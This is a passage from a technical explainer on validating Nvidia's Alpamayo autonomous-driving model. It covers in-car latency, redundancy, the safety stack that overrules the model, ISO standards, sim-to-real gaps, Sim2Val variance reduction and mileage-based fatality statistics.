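Nvidia's *Build Next-Gen Physical AI with Edge‑First LLMs for Autonomous Vehicles and Robotics* claims "production-viable latencies" for Alpamayo 1 on DRIVE Thor but gives no number. It describes the model's backbone as distilled, so the claim probably concerns a smaller model than the public one. In August 2026 Nvidia expected the first production cars with distilled Alpamayo models around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

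Results from the test vehicle show why developers need to measure the complete system. Alpamayo 1.5 took 959 milliseconds in the laboratory and 39% longer on the same type of GPU in the vehicle, even with nothing else running. With the sensors and other software running, it took more than twice as long as in the laboratory. Display tools caused most of the slowdown under full load. Developers can turn them off, and the production version of DriveOS, Nvidia's operating system for cars, disables debugging and logging.

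### When a chip or a camera fails

In a car with a driver, the driving software can switch itself off after a fault and hand over control. A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so it must be fail-operational, meaning it can keep driving safely after a component fails, though it may only need to do so long enough to stop. According to Fierce Sensors, Ali Kani, who runs Nvidia's automotive business with Wu, said that if one of Hyperion's sensors fails, a backup takes over so that the car can reach a safe stop.

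How the second Thor chip takes over depends on how the developer divides the work. If both chips run the complete driving software, either can continue alone, but having two doesn't make the software run faster. If the software needs both chips, the remaining one has to switch to a simpler program when the other fails. A developer therefore can't use all 2,000 trillion INT8 operations per second for normal driving and expect nothing to change when a chip fails. Nvidia puts both chips on a single board, so the power supply, cooling and wiring also need backups, or one fault could stop both.

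Losing a camera is less serious if its neighbours cover part of the same view, and radar or lidar may still detect what is there. A car that loses its telephoto camera can't read distant traffic lights as well and should slow down. Alpamayo 1.5 accepts a variable number of cameras, which helps, but developers still have to test how it drives without each one. A dead camera is easier to detect than one with a smeared lens or a frozen picture, because the dead camera stops sending images.

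When the car can't safely complete its trip, it makes a minimal-risk stop, in the place where the danger to its passengers and other road users is lowest. Braking gently from 15 metres per second, at 3 metres per second squared, takes 5 seconds and 37.5 metres. The backup has to work for at least that long, and longer if the car needs to find a place at the kerb. If a chip fails while the robotaxi is in the oncoming lane to pass the van, the backup should finish the manoeuvre before stopping, so it has to be able to steer around traffic as well as brake.

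### The three tiers of Halos OS

Halos is Nvidia's name for its whole safety programme, from chips to inspections. According to Turing Post, Kani also used the name more narrowly for the conventional safety software beside the driving model. Halos OS is the software foundation in the car, and Nvidia divides it into three tiers:

- Halos Core is the operating system, the next generation of DriveOS. Its hypervisor keeps programs separate, so that a crash in one doesn't reach the vehicle controls.
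- Halos SDK connects the driving software to the sensors and the car. It also schedules tasks at predictable times, handles errors and records what happened.
- Halos Applications contains rule-based safety functions such as automatic emergency braking, as well as software that tracks the car's surroundings. Developers can combine it with a learned model such as Alpamayo.

Scheduling alone can't make a reasoning model's run time predictable, because the model takes longer to generate a longer explanation. The developer also needs to limit the explanation's length or plan for when the model misses its deadline.

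Nvidia says the active safety functions have five stars from NCAP, a family of consumer crash-test programmes. The rating is good evidence that the emergency braking is useful, but NCAP tests cars with a driver, so it is only weak evidence that the software can replace one.

### How the second stack overrules the model

DRIVE AV, Nvidia's driving software, runs two systems, or stacks, in parallel. A learned model does the core driving, and a conventional stack provides redundancy and guardrails. Nvidia describes the conventional stack as a "safety-certified perception and planning stack", so it can detect objects and plan a path itself. Its planning follows rules that engineers wrote, but its perception presumably still relies on trained networks, since nobody has found good rules for recognising a pedestrian in an image.

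RoboHorizon reports that the car picks between the two stacks, but Nvidia's product descriptions don't give the rule for choosing. The usual method is to check the learned model's path against the conventional stack's picture of the road. If the path would hit an object, leave the road or break a speed limit, the car follows a safer path from the conventional stack or brakes.

Suppose the robotaxi is travelling at 10 metres a second and the model plans to pass the van just as a cyclist enters the gap. The conventional stack predicts that the car will hit the cyclist and rejects the plan. The car travels 2.5 metres during a delay of 250 milliseconds, then needs another 12.5 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared. If the stack rejects the plan with 15 metres left, the passengers feel firm braking. If it does so with only 10.5 metres left, the car has to brake at 6.25 metres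 per second squared, and the car behind may hit it.

An early, cautious check will also reject some safe paths. For example, a rule against ever crossing the centre line would leave the robotaxi stuck behind the van. These limits therefore affect how well the car drives, and developers need to test both stacks together.

### What the second stack can't catch

The check works only if the conventional stack detects the danger. The probability that both stacks miss the same pedestrian is

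$$P(A\text{ and }B)=P(A)\,P(B\mid A)$$

where *A* is a miss by the learned model, *B* a miss by the conventional stack, and *P*(*B* | *A*) the chance of *B* when *A* has already happened. Suppose each misses one pedestrian in 10,000. If the misses were independent, both would miss only one in 100 million. But low sun may dazzle a camera that both stacks use. If the conventional stack misses half of the pedestrians that the model misses, the two together miss one in 20,000, which is 5,000 times as many.

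Giving the conventional stack its own radar and lidar data should make its errors more independent of the other stack's. Hyperion has the sensors to do this, but the benefit depends on which data each stack uses. Using different training data also helps, since two networks trained without examples of people in dinosaur costumes may both fail to recognise them. Outsiders could judge the benefit only if Nvidia published how often the two stacks fail together.

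Other mistakes get past the check even when both stacks detect everything. Both may predict that a cyclist will wait when the cyclist is about to pull out. The model may also choose a path that avoids collisions but is wrong, such as driving past a police officer who is waving traffic into another street. And if the software that chooses between the stacks has a fault, it can discard the better path.

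### What an ASIL D certificate covers

ISO 26262 is the main standard for functional safety in cars. It covers dangers caused by malfunctioning electronics or software, such as a memory error that changes a steering command. Engineers rate each danger by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and how easily the people involved could avoid it. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from ASIL A to ASIL D, with D the strictest.

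For ASIL D, the standard's target is fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours of operation for each safety goal. A fleet of 100,000 robotaxis, each driving 10 hours a day, would operate for a million hours a day. At exactly the target rate, it would have such a failure about every 100 days. The target is demanding for a computer, but it doesn't measure how often the driving model makes a bad decision when every component is working.

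ISO 21448 covers that second problem, known as the safety of the intended functionality. A camera that meets its specification may still fail to show a pedestrian against a low sun, and a driving model may run without error but misjudge a cyclist's speed. Engineers look for conditions that cause such failures, reduce the risk, and test for conditions they haven't thought of. The newer ISO/PAS 8800 deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. Nvidia expects Alpamayo's written reasoning to help developers meet it, though this depends on whether the reasoning reflects how the model chose its path.

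Nvidia's claims about ASIL D vary in strength. In 2025 it wrote that DriveOS 7 was "targeting" the level, and in 2026 it described Halos Core as certified and compliant with it. The specification table for Hyperion 10 lists it as "ASIL-D capable", meaning a carmaker can use it in a system that reaches ASIL D but still has to show that its own car does.

The standard also lets developers split a requirement between two sufficiently independent parts, one of which can then have a lower rating. This is probably much of the appeal of the two-stack design, because engineers can't inspect billions of learned parameters the way they inspect ordinary code. But if the conventional stack has the higher rating, it must be able to prevent an accident without help from the model.

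Nvidia also runs a Halos inspection laboratory, which checks whether partners have integrated their products safely with Halos. Nvidia says that ANAB, an American accreditation body, has accredited the laboratory. According to Nvidia's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the laboratory's reports support independent certification. The reports don't replace that certification, which is sensible because Nvidia has an interest in partners passing.

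### From the simulator to the real computer

The model that runs in the car usually differs from the one researchers trained, because storing numbers in fewer bits changes some of its outputs. In Li and colleagues' tests, 4-bit weights barely changed the average error, which went from 0.850 to 0.844 metres for the best of six paths. But an average can hide changes in individual plans. *ASENA* (2026) describes a navigation model for a walking robot on Jetson Thor. Using 8-bit numbers for its language model cut the run time from 2,735 to 1,050 milliseconds, but the model's full planned path then matched the original's on only 83% of 256 test inputs. Many of those changes may have been harmless. For a robotaxi, the scene-by-scene comparison described earlier would show whether any such changes cause new failures.

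FlashDrive was tested this way in AlpaSim on 100 clips. Collisions fell from 19% to 15% and off-road driving from 41% to 32%, while driving in the wrong lane rose from 45% to 51%. The results are encouraging, but 100 clips are too few to establish that the faster version drives better, or even equally well.

Timing also differs between the simulator and the car. In the simulation loop described earlier, the clock advances after the driving model has returned its path. Unless the developer adds a delay, a model that takes 4 seconds to compute a path gets its next image only a tenth of a second later in simulated time. On the road, a car moving at 15 metres a second would travel 60 metres in those 4 seconds. Real sensors add other differences, such as raindrops on a lens, a camera that has shifted slightly in its mount, or a cable that drops a frame.

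Hardware-in-the-loop tests check many of these effects before the car drives. Engineers put the real in-car computer on a bench and connect it to a simulator, which sends it artificial camera, radar and lidar signals. The computer drives the simulated car in closed loop and in real time, so a path that arrives late affects the simulated car as it would a real one on the road.

The simulator must also produce images as fast as the car's cameras do, which is 140 a second for fourteen cameras that each record 10 images a second. At NuRec's reported speed of 100 images a second per graphics card, this takes at least two cards, or at least five if each camera records 30 images a second. Repairing the images with Harmonizer would delay every image and take about 30 H100 GPUs even at the lower rate, so developers will probably have to do without it here or use a faster model. Nvidia lists dSPACE,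 a German maker of hardware-in-the-loop equipment, among the companies that have added NuRec to their simulation products.

Engineers can also use a bench to cause faults that would be dangerous on a street. They can unplug a camera, freeze its picture or switch off one Thor chip while the simulated robotaxi is beside the van, then measure how long the backup takes to respond and where the car stops. They can repeat the same fault at hundreds of different moments. Since the simulator's images usually bypass the lens, the bench can't test it, and developers still need a real car to find out how dirt, glare and vibration affect the cameras.

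## How closely simulated results match the road

Simulated tests are useful only if a car that passes them would also do well on the road. The difference between the car's behaviour in the two settings, called the sim-to-real gap, can hide real faults or create apparent ones. If the reconstructed cyclist beside the double-parked van is easier to detect than the real one was, the driving model can pass a test it should have failed. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) call this false confidence. In a false alarm, the car might brake for a smear in the reconstruction, and engineers might spend a week on a fault that doesn't exist on the road. False confidence is more dangerous because people rarely investigate a test that the car passed.

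Lambertenghi and colleagues examined 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real-world results. About three quarters proposed ways to reduce it, but only 61 reported more than one type of measurement, such as image accuracy together with driving behaviour. Better images alone don't prove that the test results improved too.

### Four parts of the gap

| Part | How to measure it | Possible effect at the van |
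|---|---|---|
| Sensor images | Run the same network on a real frame and on a reconstruction from the same position, then compare its outputs | The model sees the opening door only in simulation |
| Vehicle motion | Give the real and the simulated car the same commands, then compare their positions, turning rates and accelerations | The real car passes 20 centimetres closer |
| Timing | Log the delay from camera exposure to braking in both, including the slowest cases | At 15 metres a second, an extra 100 milliseconds adds 1.5 metres |
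| Behaviour of others | Compare simulated speeds, gaps and reactions with recorded ones | A real oncoming driver doesn't give way |

Measuring each part separately helps engineers find the cause of a difference, but the parts also affect each other. A late image delays the steering, which changes where the camera takes the next image. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) warns that even small inaccuracies in a model can change simulation results significantly. It also mentions that a vehicle's vibration can affect its sensors, so a fault in the motion model can cause faults in the images.

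Nvidia lets developers add artificial delays in AlpaSim to approximate the timing in a real car. A constant delay is only a rough substitute, because the real delay varies with the length of the model's explanation and the load on the computer. Replaying delays measured in the car would be better. Li Auto tries to reproduce each sensor's frame rate and the order in which data reach the driving software, according to its joint report with Nvidia.

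The behaviour of other road users is the hardest part to measure. In the AlpaSim competition, according to *Argus*, the car follows the recording for the first 1.7 seconds. Once the driving model takes over and does something the human driver didn't, there is no recording of how other road users would have responded. Comparing a reactive traffic model with other recordings helps only partly, for the reasons given earlier.

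### The same networks on real and rendered frames

Most paired experiments focus on images, since a reconstruction makes it easy to render a frame from the real camera's exact position. In *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024) ran the first large study of this kind. They used NeuRAD, then the leading NeRF method for driving data, to reconstruct scenes from the public nuScenes dataset. They held back some real frames, rendered the same views, and gave both versions to three networks that detect objects in 3D and one that maps the road.

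The scores in the table are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a network misses objects or detects ones that aren't there. Agreement measures how closely a network's detections on the rendered frames match its detections on the real ones, including its mistakes. The last two columns give the scores after further training with some rendered images.

| Network | Real frames | Rendered frames | Agreement | Real, after training | Rendered, after training |
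|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 46.3 | 31.2 | 23.5 |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 55.4 | 35.1 | 29.3 |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 76.6 | 38.5 | 31.7 |
| MapTRv2 (road map) | 64.5 | 54.0 | 71.8 | 64.9 | 56.0 |

PETR and BEVFormer perform almost equally well on real frames, but BEVFormer performs far better on NeRF-rendered ones. A developer who compared them only in simulation would conclude that BEVFormer was the better detector, even though its advantage is mainly on rendered images. This is more serious than if the simulator lowered every score by the same amount, because developers often use simulation to choose between models.

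Further training with rendered images reduced the gap for all four networks. It also made PETR worse on real frames, so its gap shrank partly because its score on real frames fell. A developer who trains a driving model this way must also use the retrained version in the car, or the simulator will be testing a different model.

These results also come from easier conditions. Lindström and colleagues excluded night scenes and heavy rain because NeRF methods couldn't reproduce lens flare or spray, and the rendered views lay between real frames on the recorded path. When they moved the cameras 2 metres sideways, BEVFormer's agreement fell from 77.4 to 59.5, even after they had trained the model to be more robust. Some of that drop would occur even with perfect images, because the view from 2 metres away is different.

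Agreement also fell with distance from the car. This matters at higher speeds, when a robotaxi has to react to objects that are still far away.

Newer reconstructions are much better. In Nvidia's own tests, mentioned earlier, a detector found nearly all the objects in NuRec's images. Those results aren't comparable with the NeRF scores because the detector, the data and the measure were different. They also come from views near the recorded path, so they don't show what happens when the driving model swerves.

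### One street in Munich, driven three ways

Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cam2Sim*, tested whether the differences change how a car drives, which a detector test can't show. They used a 450-metre residential street in Munich with three bends and parked cars that narrow the lane. A small network called DAVE-2 steered a modified Volkswagen Passat using only the front camera, while a separate controller held the speed at 20 kilometres an hour. The researchers then rebuilt the street in CARLA and had the same network drive there, using either CARLA's usual game-engine images or images from a Gaussian reconstruction.

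| | Real street | Gaussian images | CARLA images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Share of the route covered | 100% | 100% | 20 to 23% |
| Path samples outside the driving corridor | 0% | 67.3% | – |
| Average steering jitter (radians a second) | 1.167 | 0.867 | – |

With CARLA's images, the car left the road twice and crashed once. Since CARLA computed the car's motion in both simulations, the images are the most likely cause of the difference. This is good evidence for reconstruction over conventional graphics, at least for a network trained on real images. It also fits Schneider's experience that driving software behaves differently in conventional simulators.

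The simulation matched the real street less closely than the completed runs suggest. In the Gaussian simulation, the car was outside the corridor at two thirds of the sampled points, by an average of about half a metre. That may be harmless on an empty road, but it could be the whole gap between the car and the van. The simulated steering was also about a quarter smoother, so an engineer checking for jerky steering would have underestimated it.

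The sample is also small. A system that fails half the time would still complete three runs in a row one time in eight. Jannussi and colleagues call the validation preliminary, and their tool doesn't yet reconstruct moving road users.

### When a good picture gives a bad test

Simulated images can look good to a person and still make a network perform poorly. Lindström and colleagues turned the simulated cameras by up to 180 degrees and saw no noticeable deterioration in the renderings, but at 90 degrees the road-mapping network's score fell from 56.8 to 6.4. Training the network on rotated views raised the score to 35.6, so much of the drop came from how rarely its earlier training data had shown roads from that angle. In a closed-loop test, an engineer who saw sharp images could wrongly trust the simulator and expect the network to fail in the same way on the road. The engineer could also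 blame the simulator for a weakness in the network.

Repairing an image can also make it look better but make a detector perform worse, as Nvidia found with Harmonizer. A change in the camera's noise and colours that is too slight for most people to notice might still affect the output of a network trained on that camera's images.

A network can also drive well on images that score poorly. In the Munich experiment, the Gaussian images had a PSNR of only 16.72 decibels, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 15% of the brightness range, yet the network completed the street every time. A small misalignment can lower PSNR a lot while leaving the road visible to the network.

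*Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (2025) studied this problem by adding typical rendering faults to images. Some common measures reacted to slight faults that did not affect how useful the images were to people. For neural networks, Lindström and colleagues found that LPIPS and FID predicted detector agreement better than PSNR did. A developer can use LPIPS and FID to reject bad scenes with little computation, but still needs to run the driving model afterward.

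Even identical outputs may not show that a simulation matches the road, because a network could reach them for different reasons. A steering network could turn left in the real image because of the lane line and in the simulated one because of a shadow. It would then pass a comparison of outputs but fail when the shadow moved. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) therefore compares which parts of an image decide the output. It tests three fixed networks, for steering, drivable area and lane lines, on real frames from the KITTI dataset and artificial copies with the same camera path.

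### The same manoeuvre on a track

A car's motion is easier to isolate on a track, which has no traffic and lets engineers repeat a manoeuvre. Racing provides useful data because the cars drive close to the limit of their tyres' grip. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares real and simulated laps at Monza, with the same driving software and settings in both. The simulation became more accurate when it included the track's banking and slopes, although both are slight. A simulator that treats every city street as flat may have a similar error.

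In *High-Fidelity Multi-Body Simulator for Autonomous Racing* (2026), the simulator predicted the car's peak steering errors well enough to help engineers prepare for the real drive. But small errors in the simulated motion caused mismatches in how far the car strayed from its line. The simulated car also began to oversteer slightly too early, meaning its rear started to slide outwards before the real car's did. The engine's turbocharger responded more slowly in reality than in the model. An electric robotaxi has no turbocharger, but its brakes and motors have their own delays.

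A J-turn, in which a reversing car spins round and drives off forwards, is riskier to test because a failed attempt can end in a rollover or a collision. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026), researchers used simulation to find conditions in which the real test would be reasonably safe, then drove the real car at about 6 metres a second. The real and simulated cars made the same rotation, but comparing them exposed a defect that neither the simulation nor the real data revealed alone. The test doesn't show what would happen at higher speeds.

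### What Waabi's 99.7% measures

Waabi, a Canadian developer of self-driving trucks, has published the best-known figure for agreement between simulation and road. Its chief executive, Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, describes a method called pair-setting. Waabi records a real drive, rebuilds it in its simulator, Waabi World, and lets the same version of the driving software take over. It then compares the two paths of the truck:

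$$\text{realism}=(1-\text{average relative distance})\times 100$$

Waabi reports an average match of 99.7% between its simulator and the road. In Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, Urtasun says that when a truck advances 30 metres, the simulator can predict positions to within 10 centimetres. Each comparison lasts about 20 seconds, and Waabi runs many thousands of them.

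Comparing a simulated drive with the same drive on the road is a good method because it normally reveals differences that overall statistics would miss. Urtasun points out that two systems can brake hard equally often but for different reasons, such as a falsely detected pedestrian in one and a piece of tyre in the other. The comparison also covers the combined effect of the images, motion, timing and traffic. Waabi World also simulates delays in the truck's computer.

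The percentage itself is less informative. Urtasun doesn't say what the distance is relative to, but the example of 10 centimetres in 30 metres suggests that it is the distance travelled. A truck at 30 metres a second covers 600 metres in 20 seconds. Suppose the real truck changes lanes halfway through and the simulated one doesn't. With lanes 3.7 metres wide, the two are one lane apart for half the clip, so their average separation is about 1.85 metres, or 0.3% of the distance travelled. If the score is calculated this way, it is still 99.7%, although the simulator missed the lane change completely.

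The average can't show whether Waabi's simulator makes such mistakes. The five examples Urtasun describes score between 99.0% and 99.8%, and in them the simulated truck makes the same lane changes as the real one. But these are ordinary lane changes and merges, not near-crashes. Waabi's announcement also omits the number of tests, the spread of the scores, the worst cases, and separate errors for sideways and forward movement, all of which an outsider would need to judge the result.

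Urtasun calls the result "irrefutable evidence" that the simulator reproduces real driving, which is too strong. In the article, which Transport Topics republished from a news agency, Jamie Shotton, chief scientist at Wayve, calls the match strong but says its significance is unclear without technical details. Shotton works for a competitor, but his criticism is fair. Urtasun told Tech Brew (2025) that agreement across many situations "that reflect reality" would prove there was no difference between simulation and the real world. Readers can't tell from the percentage whether the tests meet that condition.

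### What Nvidia has published about AlpaSim

The most direct public evidence on AlpaSim comes from *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which describes the simulator only as an internal neural reconstruction system. Nvidia later identified it as AlpaSim. The researchers paired real drives with simulations of the same scenes, using the same driving policy in both. They compared real and simulated values for the distance to the nearest vehicle and the average distance from the lane centre, at intersections and on curvy roads. The correlation was above 0.9 for both measures, and reached 0.995 for the distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections.

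These are high correlations, but part of the reason is that the scenes differ so much. A car on an empty road is far from other vehicles in both versions, and a car in a queue is close to them in both. From the published variance, the real distances at intersections had a standard deviation of about 12 metres. With a correlation of 0.995, the typical error after the best straight-line adjustment is then

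$$12\times\sqrt{1-0.995^2}\approx 1.2\ \text{metres}$$

An error of 1.2 metres hardly matters when the nearest car is 10 metres away, roughly the average in these tests. Beside the van, it could determine whether the car scrapes the mirror. The same calculation gives a smaller error for lane position, roughly 9 centimetres.

Constant or proportional errors also don't affect correlation. A simulator that always halved the distance to other cars would have a correlation of 1. Luo and colleagues' main results don't include the average difference between the simulated and real distances.

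Other published comparisons are between simulators. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* keeps AlpaSim and the driving model the same and changes only the source of the images, which isolates the images' effect but doesn't compare the results with real driving. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) finds that tests with images rendered in advance correlate strongly with closed-loop results, but those results come from the nuPlan simulator. Two simulators that share a fault can produce matching results that are both wrong.

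### How Sim2Val uses simulation to save real tests

Sim2Val doesn't require the simulator to be exactly right. It uses simulated results as a control variate, a second measurement that helps correct for luck in a small sample. Suppose a developer wants to know the average clearance when a robotaxi passes parked vehicles. There are *n* real drives with clearances *F*, a simulation of each of those drives with clearance *G*, and *k* further simulations with clearances *G*′. The estimate is

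$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(F_i-\beta G_i)+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta G'_j$$

Suppose the developer has 100 real drives with an average clearance of 1.30 metres. Simulations of those drives average 1.40 metres, while simulations of 10,000 other drives average 1.20. The 100 streets were therefore probably easier than usual, which makes the 1.30-metre average too high. With *β* = 0.9, the corrected estimate is 1.30 − 0.9 × 1.40 + 0.9 × 1.20 = 1.12 metres.

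If the simulator always adds 10 centimetres, both simulated averages contain the same error and it cancels out. The simulator only has to get the differences between drives roughly right. The best value of *β*, and the variance of the estimate when the developer uses it, are

$$\beta=\frac{k}{k+n}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(F,G)}{\operatorname{Var}(G)},\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{k+n}\rho^2\right)$$

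where *ρ* is the correlation between real and simulated results. With plentiful simulation, *k*/(*k* + *n*) is close to 1. A correlation of 0.9 then reduces the variance to 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 of its former value, so 19 real drives provide about as much information as 100 would without simulation. With only five extra simulations for each real drive, the variance falls to 0.33 instead. A correlation of 0.5 leaves 0.75 of the variance even with unlimited simulation.

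| Road type and measure | Paired drives | Extra simulations | Reduction in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections, nearest vehicle | 138 | 781 | 82.9% |
| Intersections, lane position | 138 | 781 | 81.7% |
| Curvy roads, nearest vehicle | 75 | 423 | 69.5% |
| Curvy roads, lane position | 75 | 423 | 74.3% |

For the first row, Luo and colleagues calculate that a developer without simulation would need 807 real drives to match the precision they got from 138 real drives plus simulations. Nvidia's announcement that AlpaSim cuts variance by "up to 83%" refers to this row. With this number of simulations, even a perfect correlation would have cut variance by only 85%.

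The method gains little when the simulator is poor. In a test with a walking robot, the correlation between real and simulated speed errors was only 0.07, and the variance barely changed. Luo and colleagues then trained a small network to predict the real result from the simulated one and the robot's commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62, so 145 paired tests could replace 200 real tests. But training the network took another 50 real tests, for a total of 195. The network is more useful if a developer can train it on data from elsewhere, as the researchers did in a separate simulated-driving experiment.

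### Why the paired drives must be representative

The estimate is unbiased only if the real drives and the extra simulations both come from the kind of driving the developer wants to measure. The two simulated averages then have the same expected value, so on average the correction is zero and the real drives determine the answer. (Using the same data to calculate *β* adds a very small bias, which separate data would remove.)

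Suppose all the paired drives take place in dry weather, but the robotaxi will spend a fifth of its time in rain. In rain, the real car passes parked vehicles with 30 centimetres less clearance, perhaps because the cameras detect them later. The simulator doesn't reproduce this difference, so however much rain its extra simulations include, the estimate of average clearance is too high by 0.2 × 30 = 6 centimetres. Running more simulations makes the estimate look more precise without correcting this error.

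Developers also tend to collect interesting drives, such as those with sudden braking, because they learn little from ordinary ones. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this violates their assumption. A developer can correct for it by weighting each drive according to how common it is on the road, but only if they know that frequency. Paired data from Los Angeles wouldn't be enough to show how well AlpaSim predicts driving across Uber's 28 cities, for example in a European city with trams and narrow streets.

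### Near-crashes are a different test

Comparing a simulator with ordinary driving leaves some of its most important parts untested. A car that never brakes harder than 2 metres per second squared behaves the same whether the tyres can manage 6 or 8 on that road. Thousands of gentle drives would match the simulation whichever figure it assumed, and a wrong assumption would show up only in an emergency stop.

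Small errors also matter more when the car has little room to stop. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres a second when a cyclist falls into its path 23 metres ahead. In simulation, the car responds after 250 milliseconds, brakes at 6 metres per second squared and stops after 22.5 metres. If the real car takes 350 milliseconds to respond, it needs 24 metres and hits the cyclist at about 12 kilometres an hour. With the cyclist 60 metres ahead, the same timing error would be almost unnoticeable in a comparison of the two drives.

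The other parts of the gap get worse too. When a car swerves, it leaves the recorded path, and NuRec's images are less accurate away from that path. The people around the car may also brake, freeze or swerve in ways that are rare in the data used to train traffic models.

A high overall correlation can hide errors in near-crashes. Suppose a simulator reproduces the distance to the nearest vehicle exactly in 990 of 1,000 drives and is wrong by a metre in the other 10, all of them near-crashes. If the distance has a standard deviation of 12 metres across the 1,000 drives, the correlation between simulated and real distances still rounds to 1.000.

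Sim2Val can't fill the gap either. Suppose *F* records whether a collision happened, and none of the paired real drives contains one. *F* is then always zero, so its covariance with the simulated results is zero, which makes *β* zero. The method returns a collision rate of zero, however many collisions the simulator predicts. Luo and colleagues say their method concerns averages and that rare, severe outcomes need separate work.

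Paired data on near-crashes are scarce because nobody can ethically stage them with real cyclists. Engineers can use dummies on a proving ground, but they can't reproduce the same light and weather each time. Waabi's *Mixed reality testing pushes the boundaries of AV safety* describes driving a real truck on a closed track while software inserts simulated road users into its camera and lidar data. This lets engineers safely test an emergency stop with real brakes and tyres. But the road users' appearance and behaviour still come from the simulator, so engineers can't use the test to check how realistic they are.

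The remaining source is the fleet. When a robotaxi has a real near miss, its developer can rebuild the scene and check whether the same software comes equally close to a crash in simulation. If one drive in 1,000 includes a near miss, a sample of 138 drives has an 87% chance of containing none, and a developer would need about 100,000 drives to collect 100. Nvidia could start with the near misses it already has and publish their simulation error separately from that of ordinary drives.

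## What simulation can and cannot show about robotaxi safety

Fatal crashes are so rare per mile that no developer can measure their rate by test driving before launch. In the United States, 36,640 people died on the roads in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles driven, according to TRIP's *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026). NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, puts the rate for the first half of 2026 at 1.02 in *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*.

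### How many miles without a death

If deaths occur at random at a rate of *λ* per mile, the chance of none in *n* miles is *e*^(−*λn*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

To show that its cars are no worse than human drivers at a rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, a developer needs about 272 million miles without a death. If the human rate falls to 1.02, the developer needs about 294 million, so the required distance rises as human driving gets safer.

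Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to safety* that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than the 2013 human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. At today's rate, a single death raises the requirement to about 465 million miles, and two raise it to 617 million. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles at the 2013 rate.

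The national rate is also a rough target, since it includes motorcycles, motorways and old cars. Philip Koopman, a professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, uses 300 million miles as a rule of thumb in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*. But he notes that new cars are much safer than the average 12-year-old one, which makes a fair comparison harder to pass. Koopman (2025) adds in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post, that every software update and every change in the cars' surroundings may invalidate earlier miles. If so, a developer that updates its driving model monthly would never finish the test.

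A reply in the same discussion, also titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, suggests asking how much the miles add to what engineers already know. Suppose earlier evidence, including simulation, makes them 90% sure that a robotaxi causes 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles and leaves a 10% chance that it causes 3. After 50 million miles without a death, Bayes' rule reduces the chance of the higher rate from 10% to 2.5%. If that chance had started at 50%, it would still be 19%. Simulation can therefore shorten the road test, but only if the initial confidence is justified.

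### Adding up the risk one situation at a time

Simulation promises to shorten the test by splitting the crash rate into parts:

$$\lambda=\sum_i f_i\,p_i$$

Here *fᵢ* is how often the car meets situation *i* per million miles, taken from recordings, and *pᵢ* is the chance of a crash in that situation, taken from the simulator. The numbers below are invented and are for crashes with injuries.

| Situation | Times per million miles | Chance of a crash | Crashes per million miles |
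|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a double-parked van | 5,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.05 |
| Turning left across oncoming traffic | 20,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 0.10 |
| A cyclist comes out from behind a van | 50 | 1 in 500 | 0.10 |
| **Total** | | | **0.25** |

To measure the crash rate in the cyclist row to within 20%, a developer needs about 96 crashes. Observing that many would take 960 million miles on the road or 48,000 simulated runs, which one GPU could render in about 160 hours with six cameras. Simulation reduces the work most for situations that are rare but dangerous. The left turn would need 19 million runs, although developers can reduce this by simulating its most dangerous versions more often and giving each of those runs less weight in the total.

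The total is accurate only if its inputs are. In a city with more cycling, cyclists might come out from behind vans 200 times per million miles instead of 50, which would more than double the rate to 0.55. If the developer forgot junctions where the traffic lights have failed, and the car meets 10 of these per million miles with a 1 in 20 chance of a crash at each, the true rate is 0.75, three times the estimate. More runs would not correct either error. The sim-to-real gap also adds errors to *pᵢ*, especially in near-crashes.

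Nvidia's simulated variations help developers estimate how likely a crash is in a given situation more than how often that situation occurs. In Hawkins's interview for The Verge, *Nvidia's head of autonomous driving opens up about his plan*, Xinzhou Wu says engineers can make a simulated pedestrian come out "faster, slower, at different place". Testing these versions shows which are dangerous, but not how often pedestrians in Los Angeles step out at each speed, which a developer needs to know to calculate a crash rate.

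### Situations nobody put in

The long tail of rare situations makes omissions hard to avoid. Suppose there are 100,000 kinds of unusual situation and each occurs on average once in 100 million miles. A car then meets one of them about every 1,000 miles. After 10 million miles, the fleet has met about 9,500 kinds, and about nine out of ten unusual situations it meets next will be new. After 100 million miles, more than a third will still be new.

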